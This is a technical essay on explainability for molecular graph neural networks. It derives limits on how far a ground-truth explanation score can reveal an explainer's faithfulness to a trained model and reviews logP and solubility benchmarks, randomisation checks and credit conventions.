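Explanation correlation is $r(a,g)$, the correlation between the attributions $a$ and the rule's contributions $g$. An explainer is supposed to describe a trained model, but the model enters this score only through the attributions. Judging the description requires a third vector, $m=(m_1,\dots,m_n)$, which holds the model's own contributions to a prediction under a stated credit convention. Faithfulness is then $r(a,m)$, and $r(m,g)$ measures how closely the model follows the rule on that graph.

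A benchmark with a computed ground truth supplies only $r(a,g)$. If the model has learned the rule exactly, $m$ equals $g$, so this score is also the faithfulness, $r(a,m)$. If the model has learned something else, an explainer that perfectly matches the rule is describing the wrong function. Most trained models fall between these cases, and for them $r(a,g)$ and $r(m,g)$ together set exact limits on $r(a,m)$.

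### From two correlations to the third

Subtract from each vector its mean and divide the result by its length. This gives three unit vectors $u_a$, $u_m$ and $u_g$, and the correlation between two of the original vectors is the dot product of their unit vectors. For any three numbers $w=(w_1,w_2,w_3)$, the squared length of $w_1u_a+w_2u_m+w_3u_g$ is at least zero. Multiplying it out gives

$$w^\top R\,w\ge 0,\qquad R=\begin{pmatrix}1&r(a,m)&r(a,g)\\ r(a,m)&1&r(m,g)\\ r(a,g)&r(m,g)&1\end{pmatrix}$$

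A symmetric matrix that satisfies this for every $w$ is positive semidefinite, and its determinant cannot be negative. With $x=r(a,g)$, $y=r(m,g)$ and $z=r(a,m)$, that means

$$1+2xyz-x^2-y^2-z^2\ge 0$$

Moving the terms in $z$ to one side and adding $x^2y^2$ to both sides turns this into $(z-xy)^2\le(1-x^2)(1-y^2)$. Therefore

$$r(a,m)\ \text{lies within}\ \ r(a,g)\,r(m,g)\ \pm\ \sqrt{\big(1-r(a,g)^2\big)\big(1-r(m,g)^2\big)}$$

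The bound is standard and holds for any three correlations. *Angles, triangle inequalities, correlation matrices and metric-preserving and subadditive functions* (Castano, Paksoy and Zhang, 2014) derives it from the same matrix and relates it to angles. If each correlation is the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the angle between $a$ and $m$ cannot exceed the sum of their angles with $g$. A correlation of 0.95 corresponds to about 18 degrees, so two vectors that each correlate at 0.95 with $g$ are at most about 36 degrees apart.

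The LessWrong post *when is correlation transitive* proves the bound by splitting each vector into a part along the shared one and a remainder. In the present notation, let $h_a$ be what is left of the attributions after removing the part that the rule accounts for, and let $h_m$ be the same for the model's contributions. Then

$$r(a,m)=r(a,g)\,r(m,g)+\sqrt{\big(1-r(a,g)^2\big)\big(1-r(m,g)^2\big)}\;\,r(h_a,h_m)$$

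Only $r(h_a,h_m)$ is unknown. It is 1 if the explainer departs from the rule exactly where the model does, as a faithful explainer should, and −1 if it departs in the opposite direction. Both extremes are possible, so the two correlations alone can't give tighter limits.

The toy network for ethanol provides a check of the bound, with its zero-baseline Shapley values, (0.4, 0.6, −2), as $m$. These values correlate at 0.998 with the rule, and the CAM attributions score 0.63, so the bound puts $r(a,m)$ between 0.57 and 0.68. A direct calculation gives 0.57. With three atoms, only one direction is perpendicular to both $g$ and the constant vector, so $r(a,m)$ always equals one of the two limits. In larger molecules it can lie anywhere between them.

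The limits also apply to averages over a test set if all three averages cover the same graphs, because an average of positive semidefinite matrices is also positive semidefinite.

### What the bound permits

| Score $r(a,g)$ | Model and rule $r(m,g)$ | Lowest possible $r(a,m)$ | Highest possible $r(a,m)$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 1 | 0.95 | 0.95 |
| 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 1 |
| 0.95 | 0.5 | 0.20 | 0.75 |
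| 0.3 | 0.3 | −0.82 | 1 |

When $r(m,g)=1$, the square root is zero and the score equals the faithfulness. People who use ground-truth benchmarks implicitly assume that $r(m,g)=1$. This is guaranteed only if someone has built the rule into the network and $m$ and $g$ follow the same credit convention.

If both known correlations are 0.95, faithfulness is at least 0.80. A good score for a model that nearly follows the rule is therefore solid evidence about the explainer, but the guarantee weakens quickly as the correlations fall. For two equal correlations $c$, the lower limit is $2c^2-1$, so guaranteeing a faithfulness of 0.9 requires both to be about 0.975. As *when is correlation transitive* points out, the third correlation is certain to be positive only if $c$ exceeds about 0.71.

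With the same score of 0.95 but $r(m,g)=0.5$, faithfulness is between 0.20 and 0.75. The upper limit matters most because it rules out perfect faithfulness. A perfectly faithful explainer would have $a=m$ and score 0.5, so an explainer that scores 0.95 must describe the model inaccurately. More generally, an explainer is not perfectly faithful if $r(a,g)$ differs from $r(m,g)$, and if it agrees with the rule better than the model does, it has added information that did not come from the model's behaviour.

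If an explainer scores perfectly, so that $r(a,g)=1$, then $r(a,m)=r(m,g)$. Suppose the rule marks three atoms of a ten-atom molecule, but the network has learned to respond to three other atoms that usually occur alongside them. An explainer that returns the rule's mask scores 1, but that mask has a correlation of −0.43 with the network's contributions.

If both values are 0.3, faithfulness can be anything from −0.82 to 1. The explainer may be reproducing the contributions of a model that has mostly missed the rule, or its attributions may be close to the opposite of those contributions. Such a score is not enough to judge the explainer.

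The bound covers the worst and best cases, but a typical value may be more useful. *When is correlation transitive* shows that if the three vectors point in random directions, subject to the two known correlations, the third correlation equals their product on average. For a score of 0.95 and a model correlation of 0.5, that is 0.475. Random directions describe the relation between $a$ and $m$ poorly, however, because an explainer computes its attributions from the model. A more realistic assumption is that the explainer's errors in describing the model are unrelated to the rule. The score is then the product $r(a,m)\,r(m,g)$, so an explainer with a faithfulness of 0.9 would score about 0.72 on a model with $r(m,g)=0.8$ and about 0.27 on one with $r(m,g)=0.3$. Under this assumption, the score understates the explainer's quality and never exceeds $r(m,g)$.

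### Reading high and low scores

| | Model follows the rule | Model does not follow the rule | Unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| High score | The explainer is faithful. | The explainer is not faithful, although it looks right. | Either the model learned the rule and the explainer is faithful, or the explainer matches the rule for some other reason. |
| Low score | The explainer is not faithful, or it uses a different credit convention from the ground truth. | The score does not settle whether the explainer is faithful. | The model, the explainer, the credit convention or several of these may be responsible. |

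Akhavan Rahnama (2023), in *The Blame Problem in Evaluating Local Explanations and How to Tackle It*, calls the difficulty in the last column the blame problem. He illustrates it with a small neural network trained on clusters of synthetic points. For one cluster, the designers of the data declared a feature unimportant, but the nearest part of the network's decision boundary depends on that feature. An explainer that reported the feature as important would be right about the network but would score lower.

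The same doubt applies to graphs. *BAGEL* (2022), a benchmark for GNN explanations, notes that when researchers plant a pattern in an artificial graph, it is not always clear whether the model uses it. The benchmark instead starts with nodes whose labels are wrong, adds decoy edges to the graph and retrains the GNN. It then tests only the nodes whose predictions have become correct, and counts how many decoys the explainer finds. The changed prediction is some evidence that the model relies on the decoys, but it does not show how much credit each decoy deserves. This method is therefore better suited to testing whether an explainer finds the decoys than to computing a correlation.

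In regression tasks, researchers usually rely on accurate predictions instead. Mamalakis, Ebert-Uphoff and Barnes (2021), in *Neural Network Attribution Methods for Problems in Geoscience*, generated a million artificial maps of sea surface temperature with 458 grid points each, and defined the target as a sum of one nonlinear function per grid point. They made the dataset far larger than real climate records so that the network could approximate this sum very closely. They consider the terms of the sum a fair ground truth only when the network does so, and they add that some discrepancy always remains. Accurate predictions are also weaker evidence than a high $r(m,g)$, since different sets of contributions can have the same sum and GNNs can predict well from shortcuts.

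In Rasmussen and colleagues' logP experiments, two molecules had low scores for different reasons, even though the GNN's predictions were almost perfect. For one, which contains chlorine, the Crippen rule gives a logP of 3.87 and the GNN predicted 3.92, but the attributions from deleting atoms had a correlation of −0.32 with the ground truth. The chlorine atom is one of the largest positive contributors under the rule, but its attribution was negative because deleting its node raised the prediction by 0.53. When Rasmussen and colleagues replaced the chlorine with hydrogen instead, the prediction fell by 0.68, almost the same as the 0.65 under the rule, so the GNN had evidently learned chlorine's effect on logP.

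The cause was in the input features. Those of the carbon next to the chlorine included its numbers of non-hydrogen neighbours and hydrogens. Deleting the chlorine node left these features unchanged, so the GNN received a carbon whose recorded neighbour count did not match the graph. After Rasmussen and colleagues retrained the GNN without such features, deleting the chlorine lowered the prediction by 0.61. However, the correlation for the molecule rose only to −0.25, and the average cosine similarity over the test set fell from 0.47 to 0.45.

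The other molecule contains a furan ring, and here the problem was in the model. A random forest predicted the molecule's logP to within 0.01, but it had learned that the ring's contribution changes sign depending on other parts of the molecule, which cannot happen under an additive rule. The prediction error would not have identified the cause in either case. Rasmussen and colleagues found it by making specific changes to the input and observing the response, which amounts to measuring a few entries of $m$.

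Training on solubility instead of logP, as in Henderson and colleagues' Crippen experiment, lowers $r(m,g)$ across the whole test set. A perfectly faithful explainer would score exactly $r(m,g)$ there. That score would look poor compared with 1, and an explainer that departs from the model towards the logP weights could score higher.

Agreement between explainers might substitute for the missing information about the model. In *Benchmarking explainable AI methods for toxicophore detection and toxicity prediction*, Khasanova and Tetko (2026) tested how this agreement depends on the model's accuracy, using a network that takes molecules as text rather than as graphs. They flipped between 0 and 50% of the training labels for mutagenicity and compared five explainers. Agreement weakened as the network's AUROC fell, with a sharper drop at around 0.65. They conclude that disagreement between explainers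 mostly reflects an unreliable model.

That explanation fits some of their comparisons better than others. Integrated gradients and two closely related methods, GradientSHAP and DeepLIFT, agreed at every noise level. Flipping half of the labels at random in a two-class task removes all their information about mutagenicity, so agreement at that noise level cannot show that the network had learned it. Similar methods applied to the same network tend to produce similar attributions, whatever the network has learned, so close agreement among them would not raise a lower limit on $r(m,g)$.

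### High scores that come from the input

If the model did not follow the rule and the explainer is not faithful, a high score is still likely when the attributions and the rule both depend on something simple in the input, such as atom type. Otherwise, a high score is probably a coincidence, and an unlikely one in a molecule with more than a few atoms.

Suppose the rule is "contains chlorine" and each atom has its atomic number as a feature. Chloroethane then has the features (6, 6, 17) and the mask (0, 0, 1). An explainer that ignores the network and returns the features has an explanation correlation of exactly 1. Practical explainers are less crude, but gradient times input can score close to 1 in the same way if the slopes are similar for all atoms, because the features then determine how the attributions differ between atoms. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes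 this effect in images of handwritten digits, where multiplying by the difference from a black baseline gives every black pixel an attribution of zero. The attribution map therefore shows the outline of the digit regardless of what the network has learned.

An explainer can also introduce information about the data deliberately, as observational Shapley values did in Chen and colleagues' gene experiment.

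To check whether the score depends on the input alone, one can replace the trained weights with random numbers, run the explainer again on the same graphs, and recompute the score. If the score barely changes, nothing the network learned in training was necessary for it. This control is stricter than assigning random numbers to the atoms, which removes any connection to the input as well as to the model.

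The usual version of the test compares attributions before and after randomisation and needs no ground truth. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) reports such experiments on Inception v3, an image-recognition network. One procedure re-initialises the weights from the top layer down until no trained weights remain, while another re-initialises one layer at a time. Guided backpropagation, a gradient method that passes only positive signals back through the network, produced the same maps however much of the network was random. Rank correlations for plain gradients and integrated gradients fell at first and then barely changed.

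GNNs for molecules show a similar problem. In *Reliable Graph Neural Network Explanations Through Adversarial Training*, Loveland, Hiszpanski and colleagues (2021) trained GNNs that distinguished 402 explosives from 2,524 pharmaceuticals with 99% accuracy. They trained ten networks and compared each with 50 randomised versions. The average correlation between attributions from the trained and randomised networks was 0.50 for plain gradients and 0.47 for GradCAM, which resembles CAM but uses gradients as weights. Training the networks on deliberately perturbed atom features reduced the correlation for gradients to 0.41 and left GradCAM at 0.47.

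These numbers are not enough to determine how high the explanation correlation would be on a randomised network. Suppose an explainer scores 0.9 on a trained network, and its attributions for that network correlate at 0.5 with those for a random network. By the three-vector bound, the random network's score could be anywhere between 0.07 and 0.83, so training could account for nearly all of the agreement with the rule or very little of it. When a ground truth exists, scoring the random network against it is therefore better than inferring the result from the similarity of the attributions.

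A trained–random correlation is also hard to interpret without a reference value. In *GNN-VIEW*, Lucatelli, Unterhuber and colleagues (2026) supply several for a weather-forecasting GNN. They randomised all its weights with five different seeds and calculated Pearson correlations between trained and random attributions, between random attributions from different seeds, and between each kind of attribution and the input. For integrated gradients, the trained network's maps were always less correlated with the random networks' maps than those were with each other. The maps had almost no spatial correlation with the input, but the ranking of weather variables by total attribution partly followed the size of the variables, so an explanation can depend on training at one level of detail and on the input at another.

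Passing the test does not establish that an explainer is faithful. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) shows that an explainer can do well by producing noisy attributions, since noise lowers the correlation between any two maps. It also shows that randomising a network's upper layers changes some statistics of its activations only slightly, so we should expect clean explanations to stay somewhat similar after randomisation.

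Failing the test is ambiguous too. Akhavan Rahnama objects that randomisation is not guaranteed to destroy everything useful in a network, and if something useful survives, similar explanations could be correct for both the original and randomised versions. For example, we can keep the message passing of the toy network for ethanol and draw its two readout weights, $u$ for carbon and $v$ for oxygen, independently from a normal distribution centred on zero. Gradient times input then gives $(2u,3u,2v)$, which describes the network accurately for every draw because the network is linear. Yet about three quarters of the draws have an explanation correlation above 0.9 or below −0.9, with the two signs equally common.

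A random network can score high here through no fault of the explainer, because a molecule with two carbons and one oxygen offers few ways to distribute credit by atom type, and most of them resemble the rule or its negative. The high score shows that the benchmark can produce such scores without training. It takes further tests to determine whether the explainer ignores the weights. One random network is also too few, because its weights apply to every molecule in the test set, so a lucky sign can raise the whole average. The average over many seeds would be close to zero.

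### A perfectly learned rule need not score 1

Suppose a network exactly computes the rule $y=x_1x_2+x_3$, and a fourth input, $x_4$, has no effect. All four inputs are 1 and the baseline is 0, so the output is 2. In the Shapley calculation, $x_1$ raises the output by 1 if it is added after $x_2$ and by 0 otherwise, so it gets ½ on average, as does $x_2$. Under the removal convention, each gets 1, because removing either one reduces the product to 0.

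| | Shapley values | Integrated gradients | Removal | Gradient times input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_2$ | ½ | ½ | 1 | 1 |
| $x_3$ | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| $x_4$ | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score if $g$ is the Shapley values | 1 | 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| Score if $g$ is the removal scores | 0.82 | 0.82 | 1 | 1 |

For the score of 0.82, the deviations from the mean are (0, 0, ½, −½) for the Shapley values and (¼, ¼, ¼, −¾) for removal. Their dot product is ½, and the product of their lengths is $\sqrt{1/2}\times\sqrt{3/4}=0.61$. Dividing the first by the second gives the score. The network has learned the rule and each method has correctly applied its own definition of a contribution, but which explainers appear to be better depends on the benchmark's choice of ground truth.

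The disagreement grows with the number of inputs that act together. If the product has three factors instead of two, the correlation between Shapley values and removal scores falls to 0.61, and with five factors it is 0.39. Functional groups often consist of several atoms that a rule requires together, so differences this large are possible in chemical benchmarks.

Redundant inputs cause the opposite problem. In a molecule with two benzene rings, removing one atom from one ring does not change the label "contains a benzene ring". For a model that has learned this rule exactly, the removal scores are zero for every atom and the correlation is undefined, while Shapley values assign credit to both rings.

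This dependence on the credit convention limits the whole argument, because $m$ has no definite value until someone chooses a convention. Whether the chlorine attribution is correct similarly depends on how removal is defined. Deleting the node while leaving its neighbour's features unchanged raises that GNN's prediction by 0.53, so the negative attribution is accurate under that definition. It is wrong only if "without chlorine" means a molecule with hydrogen in its place, which is what a chemist would normally mean and what the GNN had seen in training.

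When features are correlated, Shapley values also depend on what it means for a feature to be absent. Chen and colleagues consider the model $x_1+2x_2+3x_3$ with average inputs of 0 and an observation of (1, 1, 1). The interventional Shapley values are (1, 2, 3). If $x_2$ and $x_3$ are correlated, the observational Shapley values divide the credit between them more evenly, approaching (1, 2.5, 2.5) as the correlation approaches 1. The correlation between these two sets of values is 0.87, even though the model is linear and has no interactions.

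For $r(m,g)$ to show whether a model has learned the rule, $m$ and $g$ must therefore follow the same convention. An explainer that estimates Shapley values needs the rule's Shapley values as its ground truth, and one that removes fragments needs a ground truth computed by removing the same fragments. If the benchmark uses a mask, even an ideal model can have a low $r(m,g)$. For the rule "contains fluorine and a carbonyl group" in the previous section, the correlation between the Shapley values and the mask was 0.76. If a model computes that rule exactly, a score of 0.95 against the mask guarantees only that the explanation's correlation with the model's Shapley values is at least 0.52.

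The bound is useful for published scores, where the reader may have a rough idea of $r(m,g)$ but no access to the model. Someone who can compute $m$ for a trained model doesn't need the bound, because they can calculate $r(a,m)$ directly. Computing $m$ is feasible for small graphs, where a computer can run the model on every subset of the atoms, and for linear models, where the contributions are the weights times the inputs.

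The other limit is that none of the three correlations measures magnitude. If a model's contributions are all half of the rule's, $r(m,g)=1$, but the model predicts half of every target value. Rasmussen and colleagues' random forest predicted a logP of 3.58 for a molecule whose value under the rule is 0.02, yet its score for that molecule was well above its average.

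## What scores have explainers of trained GNNs reached?

On the Crippen logP task, the best explainer of a trained GNN in Henderson and colleagues' tests reached an average Pearson correlation of 0.28. The same explainer had an AUROC of 0.99 at finding a benzene ring. Both tasks come from a benchmark that Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues published in 2020, and later studies of logP explanations build on or respond to it.

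### The 2020 benchmark

The benchmark covers four GNN architectures, which differ mainly in how they form messages. In the graph convolutional network (GCN), a message depends only on node states. The message passing neural network (MPNN) also uses a learned representation of the bond, and Graph Nets adds a state vector that the whole graph shares. The graph attention network (GAT) calculates an attention score for each neighbour and uses these scores as weights when it combines the messages.

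Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tested CAM, integrated gradients and gradient times input, along with several variants. SmoothGrad averages gradient times input over 100 copies of the graph with random noise in the features. GradCAM multiplies the node states in a message-passing layer by the gradient of the output with respect to those states. One version uses the last layer and another averages over all layers. For the GAT, the attention scores can serve as attributions. They used random numbers as the control. The team chose SmoothGrad's noise settings to maximise its AUROC on the benzene task, which gives it a small advantage there.

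In four tasks, the model must predict whether a molecule contains certain groups: benzene; fluoride and carbonyl; an unbranched alkane and carbonyl; or an amine, an ether and benzene. The data contain 1,200 molecules for every combination of present and absent groups, so a model cannot do well by detecting only one of them. In three more tasks, the model must identify each node's role in artificial graphs with planted motifs, such as a three-by-three grid attached to a tree. The only regression task has 1,127 molecules and uses the Crippen contributions as ground truth.

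For each combination of architecture, explainer and task, Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues tried 195 model configurations and kept the 10% with the best test performance, averaged over four random seeds. The selected models all scored above 95%. They then averaged these models' attribution accuracy, measured by AUROC for classification and Kendall's tau for regression.

CAM and integrated gradients had the highest attribution accuracy across tasks and architectures, and 90% of the pairwise comparisons were statistically significant. Their scores also varied least between configurations, although only 37.5% of those comparisons were significant. The GCN had the highest mean score of the architectures, with 31.7% of comparisons significant. Scores for Graph Nets varied widely, perhaps because their shared state vector mixes information from different nodes. Attention scores did poorly. The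 paper recommends CAM with a GCN, or integrated gradients if the architecture rules out CAM.

Randomly initialised networks scored no better on average than random attributions. This is a useful control, but an average can be near zero even when individual scores are extreme. In the ethanol example in the previous section, most random networks scored above 0.9 or below −0.9, and the two groups cancelled out.

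A further test changed the molecules slightly without affecting the pattern or the predicted class. It used 40 molecules from each of four tasks, with ten changes to each. Attribution accuracy stayed the same on average for every explainer, and CAM's scores fluctuated least.

Choosing a model by its predictive performance does not determine its attribution accuracy. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues observed that attribution accuracy declined in later training epochs (passes through the training data), even when the model did not overfit. The timing of the decline was unrelated to how well the model generalised. On some tasks, regularisation (adding penalties or constraints to training) also changed attribution accuracy independently of predictive performance. The team calls these observations anecdotal and did not investigate the cause.

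This may happen because the model's own contributions drift away from the rule as training continues, or because the network becomes harder for the explainer to describe. In either case, two versions of a model from the same training run can predict equally well but have different explanation scores, so papers should report when training stopped along with the score.

### Attribution accuracy in deliberately damaged models

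Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues also tested what they call faithfulness, meaning that explanations of a worse model should agree less with the rule. This is different from the correlation $r(a,m)$ between an explainer's attributions and the model's own contributions. To produce worse models, they shuffled the labels in a subset of the training data, from none of it to all of it, and trained a model at each level. They then measured each model's test performance and attribution accuracy. Kendall's tau between these two quantities is the performance-attribution relative correlation (PARC).

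CAM had the highest PARC overall. With a GCN on the benzene task, CAM's attribution accuracy fell along with the model's performance, while gradient times input's accuracy did not follow performance closely. Results for Graph Nets were again erratic.

In a second version, the labels stayed correct and recorded whether a molecule contained pattern P, but a second pattern, Q, became increasingly informative about them. Half of the training molecules contained neither pattern, and a growing share of the others contained both. As that share grew, models became worse at recognising molecules with P alone and better at recognising those with both. The team measured attribution accuracy against a mask that covered both patterns. For CAM and integrated gradients, attribution accuracy tended to rise with performance, so both methods had a high PARC.

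PARC can reveal that an explainer ignores the model, because that explainer's attribution accuracy would not change when the model is damaged. A high PARC is much weaker evidence that an explainer is faithful, because a rank correlation measures only whether two quantities rise and fall together. An explainer whose AUROC falls steadily from 0.62 to 0.60 gets the same perfect PARC as one whose AUROC falls steadily from 1 to 0.5.

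The ground truth in the second version is also uncertain. The test molecules contained P alone, both patterns or neither, but never Q alone. A model that responds only to Q would therefore give the same test results as one that requires both patterns. A faithful explainer would mark only Q for the Q-only model and lose attribution accuracy.

### Pearson correlations on the logP task

Henderson and colleagues reran three of the tasks in 2021 with the GCN and the GAT. They changed the benchmark's code only as needed to add two regularisers. One encourages the dimensions of the node states to carry independent information. The other uses the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality, to concentrate the output layer's weights on a few dimensions. CAM combines those states and weights directly, so they expected it to benefit. They also tested TopRep, a version of CAM that keeps only the largest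 output weight.

The mean Pearson correlations with the Crippen contributions, over 80 trials for each combination, were as follows.

| Explainer | GCN, no regulariser | GCN, both regularisers | GAT, no regulariser | GAT, both regularisers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | −0.086 | −0.091 | −0.093 | −0.091 |
| GradCAM, last layer | 0.130 | 0.182 | 0.071 | 0.041 |
| GradCAM, all layers | 0.181 | 0.201 | 0.023 | −0.022 |
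| TopRep | 0.205 | 0.204 | 0.153 | 0.155 |
| CAM | 0.268 | 0.279 | 0.221 | 0.248 |

CAM's score of 0.268 on the GCN is clearly above the random control, but low. In a single molecule, a correlation of that size would mean that the Crippen contributions account for about 7% of the variation in the attributions. The two regularisers together add only 0.011, and Henderson and colleagues acknowledge that the regularisers did little for interpretability on this task.

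On the benzene task, CAM reached an AUROC of 0.989 for the GCN without regularisers. Random attributions reached 0.614, above the usual chance level of 0.5, probably in part because the benchmark scores a molecule with several rings against whichever valid answer fits best. The best of several random matches tends to score higher than a single one.

CAM did much worse on the amine, ether and benzene task, with an AUROC of 0.621 against 0.500 for random attributions. The task's labels follow exactly from the rule, so a mismatch between labels and ground truth cannot explain the low score. The network has to combine evidence about three separate groups, and each round of message passing also spreads that evidence to neighbouring atoms. Henderson and colleagues note that adding layers seems to improve predictions but can make explanations less localised.

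CAM scored 0.989 on the benzene task and last-layer GradCAM scored 0.678, but the two should score the same if the network averages its final node states $h_i$ over $n$ nodes and applies one set of weights $w$. The gradient of the output with respect to each node's state is then $w/n$, so GradCAM's attribution is $w^\top h_i/n$, which is CAM's attribution divided by $n$. Dividing all of a graph's attributions by the same number changes neither the AUROC nor Pearson's $r$. Presumably the two implementations differ in some detail that isn't in the definitions, such as which layer they use. The benchmark's ranking of explainers may therefore partly reflect differences in implementation.

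Henderson and colleagues also surveyed 15 medicinal chemists at Bayer, using a GNN trained on the company's own measurements. The chemists answered 24 questions about which map best explained a molecule's solubility, melting point or logD, a version of logP that depends on acidity. They chose maps from the regularised model more often than chance, but their preference for ordinary CAM maps did not differ significantly from their preference for random ones. The regularisers thus made more difference to the chemists' choices than to the logP correlation, although the survey used other models and properties and measured chemists' opinions.

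### Solubility labels or logP labels?

How to interpret CAM's 0.268 depends on what the network learned to predict, and the two papers disagree about that. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues say their models predict logP. They concede that a model could do so without following Crippen's rules, but think this unlikely because their models are so accurate. Henderson and colleagues, who worked with the released code, write that the labels are measured solubilities, and they attribute the low correlations to this. Rasmussen and colleagues give the same account.

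Most of the evidence favours solubility. Sanchez-Lengeling and colleagues say they used the Delaney solubility dataset, and the people who reran the benchmark describe its labels as solubilities.

The sign of the scores is harder to reconcile with this account. Oily molecules dissolve poorly in water, so an atom that raises logP tends to lower solubility. *MolLedger*, which also uses Delaney's solubility data, therefore pairs solubility with the negative of the Crippen contributions and reports the strength of the relation as $r$ = 0.83. If higher labels meant higher solubility, the contributions in a network that had learned them, and in a faithful explanation of it, should correlate negatively with Crippen's. However, CAM's average scores are positive for both architectures.

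Labels with a reversed sign, logP labels, or CAM attributions that describe the networks badly would each explain the discrepancy. Solubility labels remain the better-supported explanation, but only checking the label values in the released files can show whether it is correct. If the labels were Crippen values, the low correlations would be evidence of a problem with CAM or the networks instead of the benchmark.

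### Models trained on Crippen values

Henderson and colleagues suggested training on logP and using the Crippen contributions as ground truth, but did not try it. Rasmussen and colleagues tried it in 2023, using Crippen values as labels, so the labels and the ground truth came from the same rule. They trained on up to 150,000 drug-like molecules and tested on 5,000.

Their main model was a random forest of 200 decision trees, not a GNN. Its input was a fingerprint, a list of 2,048 ones and zeros that record which small fragments a molecule contains. The attributions had an average cosine similarity of 0.54 with the Crippen contributions. This rose to 0.75 after the team adapted the ground truth to the fingerprint's fragments.

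Part of that increase is automatic, since an attribution that spreads the predicted logP evenly over all atoms also improves under the same change, from 0.32 to 0.61. Pearson's $r$, which does not reward a uniform attribution, rose too. That is better evidence that the explainer had been measuring the effect of fragments all along.

One molecule with a pyrrolidone ring shows both the benefit and the limits of the adapted ground truth. Removing the ring's carbonyl carbon from the fingerprint deletes ten fragments, which cover the whole ring and part of what is attached to it. Their Crippen contributions nearly cancel. With the adapted ground truth, the correlation for this molecule rose from 0.54 to 0.97. But only nine of its 41 fragments had a noticeable effect on the prediction, and none of the nine came from the ring. The forest had learned that each ring fragment contributes almost nothing,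 whereas under the rule most of them make sizeable contributions that cancel. The correlation is near-perfect despite this difference because the totals are almost the same.

Rasmussen and colleagues also applied a second explainer to the same forests, which replaces an atom with a dummy atom instead of deleting its fragments. With the adapted ground truth, its average cosine similarity was below that of the uniform attribution at every training set size. The models and the ground truth were the same as for the first explainer, so the difference in scores must come from the explainer. The dummy atom probably lowers the scores by introducing new fragments that make their own contributions.

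More training data improved the correlation only slowly. With the original contributions as ground truth, the mean $r$ was 0.34 for 100 training molecules, 0.43 for 1,000 and 0.46 for 150,000. Over the same range, the number of test molecules whose summed attributions had the wrong sign rose from 84 to 672, an error that Pearson's $r$ does not measure.

Rasmussen and colleagues compare their 0.43 with the best averages from the two earlier studies, 0.37 and 0.28, and call them "not too different". However, the 0.37 is a Kendall's tau. If both sets of scores followed a normal distribution, it would correspond to a Pearson correlation of about 0.55, which is higher than 0.43. Crippen contributions are not normally distributed and contain many ties, so this conversion is only an illustration. The studies also used different molecules and probably different labels, so the numbers do not support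 a ranking.

The GNN in the same study had three message-passing layers and predicted logP more accurately than the forest, with a root-mean-square error of 0.16 compared with 0.75. But its attributions, computed by deleting one atom at a time, agreed slightly less well with the original contributions than the forest's did, with an average cosine similarity of 0.47.

The contrast is clearer in the four molecules that Rasmussen and colleagues examined under both models. They chose these molecules to illustrate different outcomes for the forest, so they are not a representative sample. The correlations in the table use the original Crippen contributions.

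| Molecule | Forest: prediction error | Forest: $r$ | GNN: prediction error | GNN: $r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a pyrrolidone ring | 0.32 | 0.54 | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| With a sulfone group | 1.38 | 0.00 | 0.13 | 0.88 |
| With a furan ring | 0.01 | 0.61 | 0.15 | 0.75 |
| With a pyrimidine ring | 3.56 | 0.63 | 0.10 | 0.88 |

The GNN predicted the first molecule's logP correctly to two decimal places, but its attributions barely correlated with the rule. They were wrong around the amide bond and for the halogen atoms. The halogen errors recurred in other molecules, including the chlorine example in the previous section, where the GNN had learned the effect but the deletion procedure obscured it. Over the whole test set, the correlation between the forest's errors and its agreement with the adapted ground truth was only −0.11.

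Most properties have no rule to compare attributions with, so Rasmussen and colleagues checked whether agreement between the two models' attributions could be used instead. Across molecules, the forest's attributions tended to be closer to the Crippen contributions when the two models agreed more, with a correlation of 0.56. The correlation was only 0.30 for the attributions of the GNN, the more accurate model. Agreement between models is therefore a rough guide at best.

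### Later studies

Yokogawa and Suda's *Interpretable attribution assignment for octanol-water partition coefficient* (2023) also moves from solubility to logP. It combines a new GNN with a modified version of integrated gradients and evaluates the attributions for accuracy, consistency and stability. The 2020 benchmark has criteria with the same three names, plus a fourth, faithfulness, which this paper omits. A logP model is a fairer test than a solubility model, but the Crippen contributions are the exact ground truth only if the labels are Crippen values.

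Several studies from 2025 and 2026 measure agreement in other ways. Proszewska and colleagues' 2025 benchmark uses the AUROC. Shi and colleagues use GNNs to predict how strongly compounds inhibit six kinases, a family of enzymes. They score the explanations with a "global direction" score for whole graphs and a colouring accuracy for individual atoms. They report that both measures improve when they add penalties that make the network keep or suppress whole regions of a molecule.

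The datasets are small, with 63 to 216 compounds per kinase. These form up to 11,210 pairs, and Shi and colleagues assign each pair to the training or test set by its first compound only. The second compound in a test pair may also occur in the training data, so the scores partly measure explanations of molecules the network was trained on.

*Fragment-Level Graph Encoding for Interpretable Molecular Property Prediction* counts how often the fragment with the highest attribution belongs to a class that chemists already consider relevant. For PTR1, an enzyme of the parasite that causes sleeping sickness, integrated gradients picked such a fragment 3.2 times as often as chance. But none of the PTR1 models had a lower squared error than a constant prediction on the 25 test molecules. Some of the hits may be due to fragment size, because each fragment's features are the sum of its atoms' features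 and integrated gradients multiplies by those features. Large fragments can therefore get high attributions even from a poor model.

In *MolLedger*, Pearson's $r$ is part of the training objective. The model's prediction is the sum of its atom scores $s_i$. During training, a penalty compares these scores with reference values $g_i$, which for some properties are the Crippen contributions. Both lists are first rescaled to a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and the penalty is proportional to their mean squared difference:

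$$\frac1n\sum_i\left(\frac{s_i-\bar s}{\sigma_s}-\frac{g_i-\bar g}{\sigma_g}\right)^2=1+1-2r(s,g)=2\big(1-r(s,g)\big)$$

Reducing the penalty is therefore the same as increasing the correlation. For properties that should fall as the reference values rise, such as solubility, the penalty uses $-g_i$.

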